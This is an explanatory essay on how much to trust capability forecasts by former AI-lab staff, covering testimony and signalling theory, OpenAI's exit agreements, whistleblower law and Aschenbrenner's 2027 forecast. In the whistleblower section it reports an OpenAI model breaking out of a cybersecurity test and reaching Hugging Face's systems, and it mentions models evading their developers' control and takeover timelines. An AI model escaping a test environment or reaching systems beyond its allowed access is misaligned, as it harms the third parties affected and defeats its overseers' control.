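# How reliable are former AI company staff when they say what AI will soon be able to do?

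## What a departing employee's claim is and how testimony is weighed

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their staff see new models well before anyone outside does, and some who leave say publicly what they think is coming. Usually they say that a large advance is close, most often that AI will soon build better AI with little human help. A departure claim is a public statement about future AI capabilities by someone who has left an AI company or is leaving one.

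Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, made such a claim late in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quoted him as saying "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all." An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the work of AI research and so speed up AI progress. A reader who has never trained a model can't check this claim, but it's hard to ignore because, if true, it would matter more than most of what they read that year. They therefore have to decide how much to trust Kokotajlo.

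### Four statements in one

Departing employees tend to mix four kinds of statement: observations of what a model did in front of them, reports of what their colleagues believe, forecasts of when something will happen, and judgements of how dangerous it may be. This invented farewell post contains all four: "Last month our unreleased model finished overnight a project that took my team two weeks. Nobody I work with expects to be writing code next year. By the end of 2027 AI will do all of our research, and I don't think we will keep control of it." Most readers would take the whole post as inside knowledge of the future.

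Employment helps a great deal with the observation, which an outsider could not have made. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophy paper on how laypeople should choose between rival authorities, imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of the passing traffic. The driver may reasonably believe what he hears, until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A former employee who ran the tests on an unreleased model saw the results directly, but one who worked in the legal department, or who left two years ago, may be repeating what someone else said.

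When a former employee reports what people at the lab believe, having worked there helps in a more limited way. The speaker knows what colleagues say over lunch, which is evidence of what they believe but doesn't establish that they are right. Their agreement adds little if they all got the idea from one another.

Listeners give insiders too much credit for their forecasts. An insider knows the current state of the technology, which helps a lot in predicting the next six months, since the model the company will release then may already exist. For events two or three years out, he is extrapolating like everybody else, only from slightly more recent information. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is much more sceptical, citing evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance,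 and that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases. That evidence concerns experts in general, and it would be rash to apply it fully to someone who used the next model last week. It is still a good reason not to trust an insider's predicted dates just because he has seen that model.

A judgement about how dangerous AI is depends on what the systems can do, how companies and governments respond, and how much risk a person finds acceptable. Working at an AI company helps somewhat in judging the first of these, but not much in judging the other two.

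Kokotajlo's sentence is a pure forecast. He says he based it largely on a public report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, along with other evidence. It draws very little on what he saw at OpenAI. Listeners should therefore judge him as a forecaster, by how accurate his forecasts have been, before giving him any credit as an eyewitness.

### What "recursive self-improvement" refers to

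The event that departing staff most often predict is recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an explainer by Associated Press reporters, some AI companies use the term whenever AI helps improve models, while others reserve it for AI that does this work fully autonomously.

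On the loose definition, RSI already happens. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. On the strict definition, no company had announced RSI by the time of the article, in September 2026. Anthropic had just reported that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. The company used "leading" to mean that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, with humans still supervising. Anthropic did not say how far off full autonomy was.

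Suppose someone forecasts that "we will have recursive self-improvement by the end of 2027". When that date comes, AI systems at some lab write all the code, run nearly all the experiments and have tripled the pace of progress, but sixty people still decide which experiments are worth running. The forecast came true on the loose definition and failed on the strict one. On the loose definition, it was also already true when the speaker made it, which is a weakness in a forecast. The tripling is AI-driven acceleration, meaning how much faster AI progress runs because AI helps with the research. This acceleration can be very large while humans still direct the work. A person who has experienced it from the inside may be accurate in saying that the loop has started, but listeners will often think he means something stronger.

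The dates have the same trouble. Mowshowitz lists the different things that people may be counting down to when they give a timeline:

- an AI system with some particular capability
- an effect on the physical world
- a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome
- AI research with humans functionally out of the loop
- a visible takeover
- everybody's death

People betting on "2027" first need to agree on what is supposed to happen that year. The AI Futures Project, for example, uses two capability milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all the work of the best AI researchers, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz expects the first to produce the second quickly. Someone who doubts that could consistently accept a 2027 date for the AI researcher and reject it for white-collar automation. Mowshowitz also concedes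 that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, though he finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun in earnest.

### How far a claim should move a listener

Once the listener knows what the claim is, the amount by which it should change his mind depends on two probabilities: how likely this person would be to say this if it were true, and how likely she would be to say it if it were false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The rule for using it is short:

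posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds the listener gave the claim before hearing it, and posterior odds are the odds he should give it afterwards. Goldman uses the same ratio for expert testimony.

In a hypothetical case, a listener thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25) that AI will do all of some lab's research by the end of 2027. An employee then resigns and announces that it will happen. She has been saying this sort of thing for years, so the listener estimates a 0.9 probability that she would announce it if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The ratio of those probabilities is 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.375 and the listener's probability to 27%. If the announcement came instead from a man who habitually plays things down, the listener might estimate 0.4 and 0.1. The ratio would then be 4, which would raise the odds to 1 and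 the probability to 50%.

| Speaker (invented) | Speaks if true | Speaks if false | Ratio | 20% becomes, after the claim | 20% becomes, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready talker | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| Reluctant talker | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 50% | 14% |

The reluctant man is less likely than the ready talker to speak in either case, but his word is much stronger evidence. People tend to forget that silence is evidence too. If the ready talker leaves and says nothing, her silence is stronger evidence against the claim than her announcement would have been for it, unless a contract is keeping her quiet. Newspapers, however, seldom report that someone left a company without making a prediction. The listener's initial belief also matters. Someone who first gave the claim a 2% chance of being true would raise that only to between 7% and 8% on the reluctant man's word.

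Nobody hands the listener these probabilities. He has to guess at them, and three questions help him guess.

- **Access.** Which team did the speaker work on, how recently, and which unreleased models did she use? Someone with good access would probably have noticed if the claim were false, which lowers the chance that she would make it in that case.
- **Incentives.** What do money, reputation, the next job or a cause give her to gain or lose? A person with a strong reason to make a claim will often make it whether or not it's true, and that drags the ratio towards 1.
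- **Track record.** Which dated forecasts has she made before, and what happened?

Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs that suggests how much incentives can distort research. Research sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for research sponsored by drug companies. Goldman doesn't turn these figures into a likelihood ratio, but we can calculate an upper limit if we assume that half the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable report. Since only 5% of company-sponsored reports were unfavourable, at least 90% of the company-sponsored drugs that deserved an unfavourable report didn't get one. The likelihood ratio for a company-sponsored report that isn't unfavourable is therefore at most 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1. For a nonprofit-sponsored report, the limit is a little over 4. Companies may simply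 have sponsored better drugs, in which case the assumption is unfair to them. But a gap that large between two groups of trained scientists, most of them presumably honest, is reason enough to ask who is paying the people who make a claim.

### What a sacrifice proves

Some people give up a great deal when they leave, and listeners rightly take more notice of them. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of why. In its example, an employer cannot see how able an applicant is before hiring him. Weak applicants produce 1 and strong applicants produce 2. A unit of education costs a weak applicant 1 and a strong applicant 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A weak applicant who gets the education nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 he would get without it, so he doesn't enrol. A strong applicant nets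 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he does. The employer can then tell them apart, even if neither learned anything at school. The same holds for any threshold between 1 and 2.

An employer can learn about applicants from their education only if it costs weak applicants more than strong ones. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice. Spence counts time and psychological costs along with money, so a departing employee's costs can include losing friends, status and interesting work.

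A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not believe what it conveys. Jacob Coxon gave up shares before they vested, or became his own, when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Such a sacrifice is good evidence that an employee is alarmed, but rather poor evidence of how soon AI will reach a given capability. An employee who thinks his company is heading for catastrophe has a strong reason to give up the money, while one who thinks all is well has no such reason, so the sacrifice separates the two, as Spence requires. Belief in rapid progress has the opposite effect. An employee who expects his company to automate AI research within a year should expect its shares to be worth a fortune, so, fear aside, leaving costs him more than it costs a sceptic. Spence himself notes that an attribute may be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because its cost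 can be related to one ability and not to another.

American federal courts apply a similar idea to hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts. They normally exclude it. Under Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, however, a court may admit such a statement if the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement ran so strongly against his financial or legal interest that a reasonable person would have made it "only if the person believed it to be true". Under the traditional rule, as described in *Declarations Against Penal Interest* (1975), the speaker also had to know when he spoke that the statement was against his interest. By that standard, someone who resigns, speaks out and only later discovers that doing so has cost him his shares has not made a statement against his interest.

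The Supreme Court limited the exception in *Williamson v. United States* (O'Connor, 1994). A deputy sheriff had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in suitcases in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted his part and told an agent that the drugs belonged to a man called Williamson. O'Connor held that judges must assess each remark in such a confession separately. Harris gave up his only possible defence when he admitted knowing what was in the suitcases, so that remark deserves belief. His account of Williamson's role did little to incriminate Harris himself and might even have got him a shorter sentence. O'Connor reasoned that a damaging admission doesn't make the remarks beside it more credible, because mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie.

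Each claim in a departing employee's resignation letter deserves to be weighed separately. An employee who writes "I helped to build this and I regret it" is making an admission against their own interest, which is a reason to believe it. If the next line is "It will automate all research by 2027", that prediction does the writer no further harm, so the admission should not make it more credible.

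O'Connor also lists what can go wrong with a statement made out of court. The speaker may be lying, may have misperceived the events or may misremember them, and the listener may misunderstand him. A sacrifice shows that the speaker is sincere, so it addresses only the first of these problems.

An example with invented numbers shows how tight this limit is. Suppose that belief in imminent automation is so common at some lab that an employee would come to share it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. Suppose also that believers always speak up, and that non-believers do so half the time, for attention or for a cause. The ratio is then (0.9 + 0.05) ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or about 1.2, which moves the listener from 20% to 23%. If speaking up required a sacrifice so large that only believers would make it, the ratio would rise to 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and the listener would go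 to 27%. A larger sacrifice would not raise the ratio further, because the remaining doubt is about whether people in her position believe true things. A ratio of 4 would require beliefs that follow the facts more closely, with probabilities of, say, 0.8 and 0.2.

### When talk is cheap

Many claims by departing employees take little effort and carry little risk for the speaker. The person has already left, perhaps for a better job, and a post takes ten minutes to write. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models communication between a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possibilities into blocks and reveals only which block contains the truth. Under the paper's assumptions, the sender's messages are more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

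An invented example shows where the blocks come from. A former employee knows how many years remain until some milestone, and the listener considers anything from 0 to 10 years equally likely. The former employee wants people to prepare, so he would like the listener to believe in a date one year earlier than the true one. If he gives exact figures, he will subtract a year. The listener, knowing this, will add it back, so he will subtract two, and so on until the figures are useless. Two vague words, "soon" and "later", can still be informative. If the boundary between them is *a* years, a listener who hears "soon" expects *a*/2 years, and one who hears "later" expects (*a* + 10)/2. At the boundary the speaker must have no preference between the words, so the belief he wants to produce, *a* − 1, must lie halfway between those two expectations, which makes *a* equal to 7. "Soon" then covers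 everything up to seven years, and a sensible listener who hears it expects three and a half. If the speaker wants to shift the date by two and a half years or more, the boundary reaches 10, and "soon" carries no information because he says it whatever the true date is.

The speaker in this example has no bad motive. He and the listener both want things to go well, and they differ only over which way it is safer to be wrong. A campaigner for regulation or someone raising money for an AI fund could have that slant. People who leave a company no longer have the interests that came with working there, but they may gain new ones. The calculation also depends on the listener knowing how large the slant is, and newspaper readers mostly don't.

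Many employees who resign also post about what AI will soon be able to do. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extends the cheap-talk model, in which misreporting carries no penalty, to senders who also have a second channel in which it does. Here the post is the talk and the resignation is the second channel. As the penalty shrinks, the extended model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk, so a resignation adds little to the post's credibility when the employee already has a better-paid offer.

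### Choosing between experts

When two former employees contradict each other, as they often do, a lay listener has to decide whom to believe without being able to judge the science. Goldman lists five sources of evidence the listener can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, others' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

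Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five. He argues that laypeople can use them even if they couldn't judge the earlier claims when they were made, because claims become easier to check with time. His example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be one, but on the day anyone outside in Santa Fe will know. Dated forecasts about AI also become easier to check, provided that the speaker was clear about what would happen. Goldman adds that success is most impressive when a question has many possible answers, because a lucky guess is then unlikely. A bare "yes" to superhuman AI by 2027 is much easier to get right by luck than a forecast of the exact score on a particular test in a given month.

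Most people who leave a lab have no such record, so it helps to ask whether they have a reason to report accurately. Spence remarked that people who expect to return to a market repeatedly do, because they are investing in their future ability to communicate, but people who appear once do not. A former employee who publishes forecasts every few months has a reputation to protect, while one who posts a single warning may not.

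An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out about. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, such as when researchers habitually exaggerate their results to outsiders to improve their chances of funding. AI companies raise enormous sums on the promise of what their models will do, and employees who resign don't immediately lose the habits of the field. A job at a frontier lab shows that experts judged the person good at building or studying AI models, which is a different skill from predicting when models will be able to do something. Agreement from another expert adds weight only if that expert would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

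The remaining option is to judge the arguments. Goldman distinguishes statements that a layperson can check from esoteric ones that he can't, but allows that a listener who is lost in the detail may still notice that one side keeps answering objections while the other never does. This requires an open exchange of evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a class of models in which the sender may withhold information but cannot lie, because the information is verifiable. A former employee who could publish the test logs of an unreleased model would be in that position. Usually he can't, because a confidentiality duty in his contract forbids him to disclose non-public information and normally outlasts the job. The public therefore hears his conclusion but has to take the evidence on trust.

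## Exit agreements, equity and what former staff may disclose

Former employees may stay quiet for reasons other than a duty of confidentiality. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and threatened to take back their shares if they refused.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms that month after seeing the agreement. She wrote that it contained a non-disclosure provision and a non-disparagement clause, which barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024).

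Those shares were pay the employees had already earned. Tech workers often accept a lower salary in exchange for shares, which may become most of their pay. A California employment lawyer told Business Insider that threatening to claw them back was "egregious and unusual".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that the company had never used the provision and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he called the episode one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. Piper then published company documents, bearing Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading closely, but they make his account harder to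 accept.

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI wrote to former staff on 23 May, releasing most of them from the ban on criticism. It also told them that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. The release covered agreements in which the employee, but not the company, had promised not to criticise the other. Outsiders can't easily count the people who remained bound, because those people may not be free to say so.

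The promise also left open who could sell. Because OpenAI was a private company, former employees couldn't sell their shares on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which a company lets shareholders sell to investors it has approved. Critics asked OpenAI to promise in writing that every former employee could sell in all future tender offers. Even when a company won't cancel their shares, former employees have a reason to avoid criticizing it if it might not let them sell.

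These agreements affect how a listener should interpret silence. In the earlier table, the ready talker's silence lowered the listener's probability that the claim was true from 20% to 6%, but that assumed she was free to speak. If there is an even chance that a contract forbids her to speak, the probability of silence rises from 0.1 to 0.55 if the claim is true and from 0.4 to 0.7 if it is false, so the listener should drop only to 16%. The silence of former OpenAI staff was therefore weak evidence of anything before May 2024. It has been stronger evidence since, at least for the people whom OpenAI released.

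A non-disparagement clause also distorts what people do say, because it bans criticism but not praise. A former employee bound by one could safely post that the company would automate AI research by 2027, which might please investors, but would be taking a risk by posting that its next model was a disappointment. Someone who read only the public statements of people under such clauses would form too optimistic a view of the technology.

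### What Kokotajlo was ready to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the shares he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo found them hard to value, but wrote online that they probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

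He seems to have kept his vested units. OpenAI's message of 23 May applied to people whether or not they had signed, and the company said it had not cancelled anyone's vested units. His refusal to sign is still a costly signal, because that depends on the loss he expected when he made the choice. Before OpenAI backed down, he had written that he "gave up" the shares.

The refusal is good evidence that he cared a lot about being able to speak, and some evidence that he expected to have criticisms worth making. It is weak evidence about his forecasts, because someone who thought superhuman AI was thirty years away could have objected just as strongly to a lifelong restriction on what they could say. It would also be unfair to infer much about the colleagues who signed, because someone with the same views, a mortgage and no other savings might well have taken the money.

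### How shares bear on speech

An employee's financial interest in what the public believes changes as her shares vest and again when she sells them. For example, an engineer might be promised $4 million in shares, with a quarter vesting at the end of each year. After two and a half years, she has $2 million in vested shares and $2 million in unvested ones.

**Before vesting**, she loses the second $2 million if she resigns or the company dismisses her. Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares like these at Anthropic. Most people in her position will wait, so a resignation may come months after the observation that prompted it. She also has reason to be careful about raising objections at work. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections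 and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor her former colleagues can tell who is right, and those colleagues have to decide whether to raise objections of their own.

**After vesting but before a sale**, leaving no longer costs her the first $2 million of shares, but their value depends on what investors think of the company. Suppose she publicly predicts that its models will soon automate AI research. If investors believe her, the company's value rises by 1%, and she gains $20,000. But the prediction also alarms legislators and makes a law that would cut the company's value by 30% two percentage points more likely. That costs her $12,000 on average, so she comes out $8,000 ahead. If her prediction made the law five points more likely, the expected cost would be $30,000, and she would be better off saying nothing.

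Those effects are far too large for one person's post about a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If they were a thousand times smaller, she would gain only $8, which is too little to motivate anyone. It would therefore be silly to accuse an ordinary departing engineer of talking up the share price for profit. The more plausible worry is that most of her wealth depends on the technology being as powerful as she says. People find it unpleasant to doubt things like that, so she may be too ready to believe it even if she is sincere.

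A shareholder who warns about AI typically says that it will be enormously powerful, which is good for her shares, and that governments should therefore restrict it, which is bad for them. When she calls for strict regulation, she is speaking against her financial interest. By O'Connor's reasoning, that makes her worry more credible, but not her claim about how powerful the technology will be.

Once a former employee has sold all her shares, she has no stake in the price, and the company can no longer use them to put pressure on her. If she predicts that the company will automate all research within a year just after selling, she either had a separate reason to sell or doesn't fully believe her own forecast. She could have many such reasons. She may want a house, prefer not to have all her savings in one company, or object to profiting from something she thinks is dangerous. Listeners have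 less to guess about if a former employee states what she holds and when she last sold.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew its threat, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. The other six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

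The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much, they argued, since it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate by interfering with vested shares
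- to set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

OpenAI told the New York Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, while Google declined to comment. OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle, but its statement did not commit it to the fourth, which would have been a much larger concession.

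Even the signatories wanted only limited rights to publish evidence. They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first try a proper anonymous process once one existed. If every company had adopted all four principles, a former employee would still have had no general permission to publish test results just to support a prediction about 2027.

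### Conclusions without the evidence

OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, which restricted criticism of the company even when it was based entirely on public information. It kept their confidentiality duties, which restrict disclosure of internal facts, including favorable ones. Kokotajlo, who signed nothing when he left, said he was still bound by confidentiality obligations from when he joined. He can therefore call OpenAI reckless, but he can't publish an internal benchmark result to support that criticism.

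Suppose a former employee wants to tell the public that an unreleased model completed a two-week research project overnight. To judge whether this matters, an outsider would want to know what the project was, how many other projects the model had failed at, how much help it got and what the run cost. Those details are likely to be confidential, as is the result itself. The former employee can safely post a forecast instead, such as "I expect AI to do most research by 2027", but nobody can check that for a year or more, whereas somebody could have checked the original claim this week.

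The duty of confidentiality also binds sceptics. A colleague who watched the same run may think that the project was easy, or that an engineer rescued the model halfway through, but he can't publish the details either. Readers see two former employees contradicting each other in general terms. Goldman suggests watching which one answers the other's objections, but readers can't do that here because the objections that matter are about facts neither may disclose.

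Normally, listeners can learn something from a person's refusal to show evidence. If a seller could easily show you a car's service history and doesn't, you should assume the history is bad. But a former employee with astonishing test logs and one with no logs at all can both truthfully say that their contracts forbid them to share any. The refusal is equally likely in both cases, so listeners should ignore it. Ignoring it is fair to an honest person with good evidence, but it also benefits someone who has none.

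The company can choose which of its own results to publish and when. A former employee who thinks the selection is misleading can say so but cannot prove it. The Right to Warn letter said that AI companies had only weak obligations to share information about their systems' capabilities and limitations with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

Part of this problem goes away when a company releases the model, because outsiders can then test it. A claim about what an existing model can do may therefore become checkable within months. This doesn't help with claims about models that nobody has trained yet. Former employees who want people to believe them should therefore say something about the next release, in terms that outsiders can test, as well as about 2027. However, even that forecast could get them into trouble if they know the answer from confidential tests.

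### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws can override some of these contracts, but only for certain information given to certain people. The main American law written for AI companies is California's SB 53, which Digital Policy Alert lists as in force since 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars developers of frontier models from using a contract to stop a "covered employee" from making certain reports. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk".

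That second condition is hard to meet, because a catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. A forecast that AI will do all of a company's research by the end of 2027 doesn't meet this test, though a report, with logs, that the company's current model can evade its controls might.

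The employee can take those logs to California's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that the law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The law's definition of a covered employee also doesn't mention people who have already left. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and although the Attorney General must publish an annual summary from January 2027, it will be anonymised and aggregated. SB 53 may therefore help officials check a capability claim without giving any more information to a member of the public who reads the same person's resignation post.

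Another provision of SB 53, closer to capability claims, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. LawAI points out that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, covered or not, who reports a violation to the authorities. An engineer who has seen test results that contradict the company's public account of a model's dangers could therefore report them. But SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to, and in January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify. The maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, a small sum for either company, although an employee can also sue for damages.

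Congress has been considering a broader measure, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Congress.wiki, and companies could not make staff sign these rights away. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating in November. If neither the bill nor the amendment passes before the current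 Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposals.

The federal bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. Sayidali and colleagues show why this matters with the example of the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether existing law would have protected them, because they would have been reporting a danger rather than a crime. The warning would also have been a forecast of what the model could do. A forecast can therefore qualify for protection under the bill if it is about a particular system and a particular harm, but a general prediction that AI will soon build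 better AI is unlikely to be specific enough.

The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers people who have left their jobs, and LawAI notes that, unlike SB 53, it also covers family members. It can protect someone who goes public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on a report or when the breach may pose an imminent danger to the public. Under those conditions, a former employee could lawfully publish confidential test results if he reasonably believed that this was necessary to reveal the breach. This protection requires a breach, so it would not cover a former employee who revealed that a company was about to automate its own research if the company had complied with the Act throughout.

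## Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, a month before it dropped its threat to take back former employees' shares. That June he published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page series of essays in which he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Fortune (2025) described the series as a manifesto that went viral. Its claims are easier to check than most that staff make on leaving AI companies, because Aschenbrenner showed his arithmetic and dated many of his predictions. Some of those dates have now passed.

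### His time at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University at 19, at the top of his class, and then worked for the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. He joined OpenAI in 2023. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, he belonged to the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control future superhuman AI.

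OpenAI's side of the dismissal comes mainly from press reports. Citing a person with knowledge of the situation, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning, for allegedly leaking information. The Decoder added that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had been part of a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. Office politics may have played a part.

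Aschenbrenner gave his own account in June, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* episode. He said he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, and had shown it to three outside researchers for feedback. NDTV quoted him as saying, "That's the leak." He denied that the document contained sensitive information, which outsiders can't check without seeing it. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he also said that he sent the board a memo criticising OpenAI's security, that the personnel department gave him a formal warning, and that the company later told him the memo was a reason for firing him.

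Aschenbrenner didn't choose to leave OpenAI, so his departure doesn't show that he was willing to give anything up for his beliefs. He may hold a grudge, which is a reason to be cautious about his criticisms of OpenAI's security. But a grudge doesn't explain his forecast, because people who resent a former employer seldom predict that its technology will transform the world.

Aschenbrenner spent about a year at OpenAI on a team that studied how to control models. He joined after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 and could have seen early work on the next generation, but nothing that the company started after April 2024.

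### Counting orders of magnitude

In his first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner estimates how much the inputs to AI grew between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He then projects their growth to the end of 2027 and asks what a second jump of that size would bring. He measures this growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so half an OOM is a factor of about three.

One input is compute, the computing power used to train a model. Public estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, put its growth at about 0.5 OOMs a year over a decade and a half. The other is algorithmic efficiency, which improves as researchers find ways to get the same performance from less compute. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given result fell by about 0.5 OOMs a year from 2012 to 2021, and Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models. Needing a third of the compute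 is as good as having three times as much, so Aschenbrenner adds the two and calls the total "effective compute".

| Growth in OOMs | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

Aschenbrenner's two rates of 0.5 OOMs a year add up to one OOM a year, or four OOMs in four years. His best guess is five, a 100,000-fold increase, which is ten times what four years at that rate would give. The starting date explains most of the difference, because GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, more than five years before the end of 2027. With five OOMs more effective compute, a lab could repeat GPT-4's training, which he supposes took three months, in about a minute.

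He then adds what he calls "unhobbling", changes that help people get more use out of what a model has already learned, such as letting it reason step by step before it answers or giving it a web browser. METR had tested the same underlying GPT-4 model on tasks that require a series of actions. The model completed 5% of them in its raw form, 20% with the further training it had at release, and nearly 40% with later training and better supporting software.

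For the years to 2027, Aschenbrenner expected three such changes to turn chatbots into "drop-in remote workers":

- A model would take in a company's documents and messages, as a new employee does in the first month.
- It would learn to use a computer as a person does, including email and video calls.
- It would think for much longer. He reckoned that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens (fragments of words) coherently on a problem, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be equivalent to several months.

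In the last step of his argument, Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argues that another jump of the same size should lead to something like a PhD or an expert, which with unhobbling could work alone for weeks. He calls the analogy "highly imperfect", but he has no other way to infer from an amount of compute which jobs AI could do.

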